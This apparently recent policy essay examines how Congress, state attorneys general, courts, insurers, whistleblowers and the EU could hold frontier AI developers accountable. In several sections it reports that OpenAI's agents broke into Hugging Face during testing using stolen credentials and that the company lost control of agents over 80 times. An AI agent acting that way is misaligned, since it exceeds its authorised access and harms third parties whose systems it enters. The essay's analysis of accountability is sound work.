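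The clearest test was the race of Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, but the result is hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, Public First spent almost twice as much to support him, and he lost. The campaign against him also backfired in some ways. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Bores said the attacks had drawn attention to AI. Candidates backed by Leading the Future didn't always agree with it, either. After the group had spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, he came out in favour of state AI rules.

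Both networks get money from companies that Congress would regulate. Anthropic helped pay to elect sympathetic legislators and then sent members of Congress a draft bill. The bill would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, so if this is regulatory capture at all, it is an unusual kind. Legislators should still read the draft as the work of an interested party.

Leading the Future may not need to win many elections, because it is much cheaper to stop a bill in the Senate than to pass one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the vote that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

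### Counting the votes

The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills, and each chamber needs two-thirds of those voting to override a veto. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
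| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over four Republican senators is realistic, since Kennedy and Hawley have already offered AI bills. An override would take eleven, a quarter of the party's senators, and about one in six House Republicans. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only three Republicans among the bill's six sponsors. Democrats would also have to stay united, and some who want to ban superintelligence outright may not want to vote for a bill that Anthropic could accept.

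Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, his veto of the annual defence bill. He had rejected the bill partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits.

### Getting past a veto

The defence bill is also the most promising way to avoid a veto. A president has to accept or reject a bill whole, so Congress can attach a measure he dislikes to a bill he can't easily reject. Supporters of tighter chip export controls are trying this now. An AI safety law could be attached to the next defence bill, which would normally pass in December 2027, or to a spending bill. But party and committee leaders decide what goes into these bills, and opponents of regulation can use the same tactic. In 2025 Republican leaders put a ban on state AI rules into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

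Democrats could also offer Trump a bargain. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to find common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity prices and copyright. Trump has signed binding technology legislation when nearly everyone in Congress supported it. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. Few people opposed that law and it cost AI developers very little, so it is only mildly encouraging for anyone hoping he would sign a law that holds them to account.

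Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act over a veto, the president who vetoed it would control much of its implementation, because his Commerce Secretary would write the rules and decide whether to use the stop power. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Congress expects a hostile administration, that clause may be more useful than the emergency powers.

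### Law or hearings

National Law Review warns that vetoes, the Senate's 60-vote rule and disagreements among Democrats could keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 election. The historical evidence on divided government is more hopeful, though mixed. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted important laws from 1946 to 1990 and found that Congress passed about as many when different parties held the White House and Congress as when one party held both. The oil spill law was one of those passed under divided government. But the parties were less hostile then, and Sarah Binder, who later measured how much of the agenda of the day Congress failed to deal with, found that divided government made deadlock worse.

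Others say that developers can be held to account without waiting for a law. From January, Democratic committee chairs can compel companies to produce documents and executives to testify, and they have promised to do so. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas there would be. Senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, a shorter deadline than New York's.

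Congress is a good forum, in Bovens's sense, for the first two stages, information and judgement. It can also obtain documents that a company wants to withhold. In 2015 the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, defied a Senate subpoena. The Senate voted 96–0 to take him to court and won. The documents helped to show that the company had edited advertisements to hide signs of child sex trafficking, and in 2018 Congress passed, and Trump signed, a law against such sites. The inquiry had identified a culprit and produced evidence when Congress was willing to act.

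Congress was easier on the credit bureau Equifax. After hackers stole the data of about 147 million people in 2017, the company's former chief executive apologised at several hearings. Congress gave consumers free credit freezes but passed no general law on data security.

Congressional hearings could make legislation on AI developers more or less likely. A committee could demand the passages that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, or OpenAI's records of the warnings it missed, and either might turn a vague worry into a case for legislation. But hearings also give members something to show voters if no bill passes, which may reduce the pressure to pass one. Committees cannot fine a company or halt a training run. If a company defies a House subpoena, the House can refer it for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case.

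The 48-hour request has another weakness. A subpoena can force a company to hand over existing records, but it is a poor way to make the company monitor its agents or to impose a lasting duty to report each new incident. Congress would need to pass a statute to do either.

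## What holds developers to account when the federal government does not?

By mid-November 2026, ten state attorneys general, eight of them Republicans, had sued OpenAI. State officials, judges, insurers, employees and the European Union can all pressure a developer without waiting for Congress, though each lacks something a good federal regulator would have.

Federal agencies have also acted. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). In November the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases on AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). But Trump can dismiss the people who run both efforts, so a developer on good terms with him has less to fear from either.

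### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can act without an AI law because states have general laws against deceptive business practices. They can usually demand documents before deciding whether to sue. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, after prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

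Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October, mainly over harm to children and misleading claims about safety. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they sued separately so that local juries would hear the cases. The states want penalties and injunctions, and some of the injunctions could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adds safeguards.

California's suit of 16 November deals most directly with agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served a subpoena on 1 October. He learned from his inquiries that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and perhaps few were attacks on anybody. Bonta alleges that the company otherwise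 sent him little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The lawsuit gives Bonta a stronger way to get the details, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce them. The remedies he could win are less certain. He is asking for court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI said it was spending each day to search for similar incidents. It is also hard to see what profit OpenAI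 made from breaking into Hugging Face.

A court could count violations differently, however. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and in 2022 a California appeal court approved a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting each of its misleading communications about pelvic implants. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

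Florida sought the most drastic remedy on 28 September, when it asked a judge to forbid OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval while the case continues. Such an order may not work outside Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, because the law the state cites makes injunctions effective "throughout the state". No such order was publicly known by early December.

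Delaware and California have used charity law to obtain a kind of stop power over OpenAI. The company began as a non-profit, so it wanted assurance that the two states' attorneys general would not oppose its conversion into a more conventional business. They gave that assurance in October 2025, on conditions that included keeping a safety committee that can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But the committee is made up of OpenAI's directors, and a coalition of more than 50 groups thinks California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, settled for too little. In May 2026 it asked him to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

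State offices also have limited technical expertise. Even in California, the richest state, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists" only in late 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert* (2025). A small state suing OpenAI would probably have to rely on California, whistleblowers or the company's own reports for technical evidence.

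Elections can change a state's priorities just as they change Washington's. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won five attorney general offices in November's elections, including those in Iowa and Kansas, two of the states now suing OpenAI. The new attorneys general in those two states could drop the suits, but they have little political reason to. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI at once (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026)) and asked it not to displace state law.

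### Washington's attempts to displace state law

Trump wants one light national standard for AI, and he cites competition with China as the reason. "There's only going to be one winner here," he said in December 2025 as he signed an order against state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). He said a company that needed approval from 50 states would have no chance, because a single hostile state could block it.

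The table lists the main federal attempts so far. The dates of the executive order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposal come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Attempt | Date | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium on state AI rules in the federal budget bill | July 2025 | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
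| Executive Order 14365 | 11 December 2025 | Created a litigation task force and threatened states with the loss of some broadband money |
| White House legislative framework | 20 March 2026 | Congress has not enacted it |
| Justice Department joins xAI's suit against Colorado | 24 April 2026 | Colorado replaced the law before a court ruled |
| House draft with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development | 4 June 2026 | Its sponsors introduced a narrower version in July |
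| FTC policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | 1 July 2026 | Still a proposal in late November |
| Justice Department backs xAI against a Minnesota law | August 2026 | A judge was considering whether to suspend the law |

Congress can cancel a state law, as can a judge who finds that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal rule, but an executive order cannot. The Justice Department's task force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, therefore has to defeat those laws in court one at a time. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation, where Congress barred the states from regulating.

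The Colorado case shows how the administration can succeed without winning a ruling. The state's 2024 law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent illegal discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that the law forced it to change what its chatbot says. The Justice Department joined two weeks later with a different claim, that the law required discrimination (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*). On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement, based mostly on giving people notice. The lawsuit was probably not the only cause, because Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the law ever since they passed it and had already delayed it once.

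The Minnesota law bans tools that make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither law is about catastrophic risk, so these suits are weak evidence of whether California's SB 53 would survive in court. SB 53 might be harder to challenge, because it mainly requires documents and reports from developers and because the Supreme Court has made it difficult to strike down a state law just for affecting business elsewhere. In 2023 the court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly burdened farmers in other states.

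Congress is still the main threat to state AI laws, but the threat has shrunk since the midterms. In June the White House was offering to support child safety legislation in exchange for limits on state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Preemption by Congress is now far less likely, according to National Law Review, because Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

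### Suing over a break-in

Victims can sue developers, as can attorneys general acting on the public's behalf. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, for example, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

California law imposes a general duty to take ordinary care not to injure others, and according to Bonta, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it could foresee this harm. But courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away in 2015, nearby businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for negligence. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019 because the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone in the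 case.

To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable developer would have been more careful. It would have plenty of evidence, since OpenAI ran models without their usual safeguards in an environment with a security flaw and missed several warnings. OpenAI's defence that every major lab has the same problem might not help much in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though few tugs carried radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

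OpenAI could once have disputed causation on the grounds that nobody told its agents to attack Hugging Face. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, stops a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, or that Hugging Face was partly at fault. The agents used stolen credentials as well as an unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so a court would want to know how well Hugging Face had protected those credentials.

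Damage is the hardest of the four. Hugging Face found no altered models or datasets. Its losses were probably staff time, investigators' fees and perhaps some customers' trust. These look much like the financial losses in the gas leak case. Hugging Face could try suing under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims of hacking recover the cost of responding. But the Act requires intentional access and expressly excludes suits over negligently designed software. A company whose agent hacks somebody by accident may therefore not be liable under either negligence law or the Act.

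California's suit may rely on public nuisance and unfair competition because those claims don't require Attorney General Rob Bonta to show that any particular victim lost money. Congress or a state legislature could give other plaintiffs a way to recover by making developers liable for the reasonable costs of anyone whose systems their agents break into.

The clearest recent example of a private lawsuit against an AI company is Megan Garcia's. She sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including negligence, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and the next plaintiff will have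 to argue that question from the beginning.

The federal government can also try to end private suits. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a case over air pollution from the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre in Mississippi. It argued that the data centre was "critical to the economy" and to the military, and that enforcing federal law is the executive's job (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). The second argument works only against people who sue under federal laws such as the Clean Air Act, because a negligence claim under state law belongs to the victim.

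### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability works badly when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called this the judgment proof problem in a 1986 article.

Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, and a precaution would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. On average, the precaution saves society $5 billion but saves the developer only $50 million, because the developer cannot lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $200 million, a developer that cares only about money will refuse it, even though it would save society 25 times its cost. Shavell concluded in earlier work that safety regulation has the advantage over liability when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it.

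Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for a possible disaster in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose one test in 100 causes a small accident costing $2 million, and one in a million causes a $1 trillion disaster. On average, disasters then cost $1 million per test. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add $100 million in punitive damages to each small accident. The developer would pay while it still had the money, and it would have a reason to make its tests safer before a disaster happened.

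American law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and most of last summer's incidents look like carelessness. Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. In the example above, that would limit the punitive damages to about $18 million. Weil gets a little support from a 1993 case in which the Court let stand an award more than 500 times the plaintiff's actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm had it worked.

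A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows whether the one-in-a-million figure is right. If the true chance is one in ten million, the right award falls to $10 million, and jurors would have to choose between the two figures after hearing experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. Dean Ball's worry that lawsuits are unpredictable applies especially here. The method also works only if small accidents resembling the disaster happen first. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to do serious damage, there would be no earlier accident for a court to act on.

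In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort for AI catastrophes and charge each developer a compulsory fee in advance. Surveys of experts, including those at the companies, would set the fee and reward honest answers. The scheme would not need a warning accident first, but it would again rely on a federal office to judge the models, under a president who may want no fee charged.

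### Insurers

Insurers have their own money at stake, which should make them less forgiving than a friendly regulator. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that did not protect their accounts with a second login step. An insurer of frontier AI could likewise ask to see how a developer isolates its test environments, then charge more or refuse cover if it found the isolation inadequate.

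So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them yet. Insurers can survive one large claim, but they are more afraid that a fault in a widely used model will produce thousands of claims on the same day.

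The same newspaper had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance against AI risks, though one of the paper's sources said that figure was too high. Even $300 million would cover only a fifth of the $1.5 billion for which Anthropic settled a copyright case that year. Both companies had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves, which would leave no outside insurer to check their precautions.

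A legislature could change this by requiring developers to buy insurance, as Weil suggests. Nuclear power is the usual model. American reactor owners must buy private insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared fund, while federal law caps their total liability. The cap made the industry insurable but left the public with the largest risks. Weil's plan would also conflict with a California rule that stops insurers from paying punitive damages, because the state wants wrongdoers to pay them themselves. If that rule stayed, insurers would have no reason to price the risk that his punitive damages are meant to make developers pay for in advance.

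Encouragingly, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI agents that pass tests against its own standard, AIUC-1, and National Law Review now lists the standard among those that companies may want to follow. The standard is designed for businesses that use agents to answer customers or write code, so it covers a much smaller danger than that posed by a frontier developer's unreleased models. Insurers could also put pressure on frontier developers through the courts. An insurer that pays a hacked company's claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, and it may be better able than the victim to afford a lawsuit.

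### Employees

A subpoena works best if the person writing it knows what to ask for, and employees often know this. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Within three weeks Florida had quoted him in its motion to stop OpenAI's development work, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His statement was an opinion about the companies' conduct. An internal record of a specific failure would be more useful to a court, but releasing one is much riskier for the employee.

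California's SB 53 protects some of those who try, but it has gaps:

- Its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who happened to notice a hole in a test environment might not qualify, and contractors don't.
- The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or poses a specific danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads Medicare's files is nowhere near that.
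- The employee must report to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Telling a journalist doesn't count.

An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities. It helps less with AI because much of what worries researchers is legal. Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI, although senators from both parties proposed one in May 2025. Anthropic plans to go public, which could protect its staff a little more, since federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that the company has deceived its shareholders.

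Large developers must also give the employees covered by SB 53 an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must tell those who use it each month what the company has done in response. This channel may matter more than the right to sue over a dismissal, because most people would rather fix a problem than lose a well-paid job. But the company still investigates itself. Until 2024 OpenAI could threaten to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. The company gave up the practice after journalists revealed it.

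### The European Union

No American president can dismiss the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a company just for answering its questions incompletely or misleadingly, so a developer that sent the Commission the kind of reply Bonta says he got would be taking a bigger risk than it took with him.

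By early December no fine under these rules had been made public. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. European regulators have moved faster under other laws. In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, two days after asking it for information and within weeks of its chatbot's sudden success. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms after people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of women and children.

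The EU has also delayed part of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent.

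Critics blamed American pressure, which was considerable. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November, before the Commission published its proposal, the Financial Times reported that officials were considering a delay under pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies. Days after the proposal was published, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told Europeans that looser digital rules could bring them lower tariffs on steel.

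But Europe had its own reasons. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and many governments had missed the deadline for naming their enforcers. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in September 2024, before Trump's re-election, that complicated regulation was holding back European technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

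The Commission's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of its motives than either list. If it had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have postponed the rules for general-purpose models, since most of the leading developers are American. Those rules kept their original date, while the Omnibus delayed duties that fall largely on European manufacturers, banks and employers. In December 2025 the Commission also fined Musk's social network, X, €120 million under its platform law, despite the threats. American pressure probably made a delay easier to agree on, but the European reasons seem enough to explain it.

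It could still affect enforcement, where it would be harder to see. The Commission could decline to open a case, or settle for a promise, without changing the law. An order to withdraw a leading American model would be much more serious than the fine on X, and European governments that depend on American weapons might ask the Commission not to issue one.

### Which forums hold up

Only two of these forums, the EU and American courts, can compel a developer to stop before its model does harm. The EU can remove a model from its market but can't halt training or testing in California. A state attorney general would have to ask a court to do that. The court could agree if it was persuaded that the danger was serious enough, but it would normally want to see some harm first, and judges are cautious about stopping work they don't fully understand. Insurers can make a developer hesitate by refusing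 cover, and employees by refusing to work, but neither can order it to stop.

The forums have different weaknesses. For example, a trade threat that restrained the EU would not stop a jury in Arkansas. They also depend on one another, since states use whistleblowers' evidence and insurers mostly care about what courts might order their customers to pay.

| Forum | Regulatory failure | Political instability | Great-power competition | Can it stop a model before harm? |
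| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State attorneys general | Partly survives: one state can act when another doesn't, but few have technical staff | Survives: voters elect most of them separately from the president, and both parties are suing | Partly survives: Washington uses the race argument to attack state laws | Only by persuading a court |
| Courts | Survives: victims can sue without a regulator's help | Survives best: a president can't dismiss judges, though the Justice Department can oppose some suits | Partly survives: judges often defer to the government on national security | Yes, by injunction, but rarely before some harm has occurred |
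| Insurers | Partly survives: they check for their own reasons, but may exclude the risk | Survives: private contracts don't depend on who is president | Partly survives: a government could shield developers it considers strategic from liability | No |
| Employees | Partly survives: they can expose what a regulator missed, but somebody has to act on it | Partly survives: they can go to a state or the press if federal officials are hostile, at greater risk to themselves | Weak: secrecy rules could make speaking out a crime | No |
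| European Union | Partly survives: it doesn't depend on American regulators, but its own could fail | Survives changes in Washington, though not always threats from it | Weak: Europe relies on American trade and defence | Yes, for models on its market |
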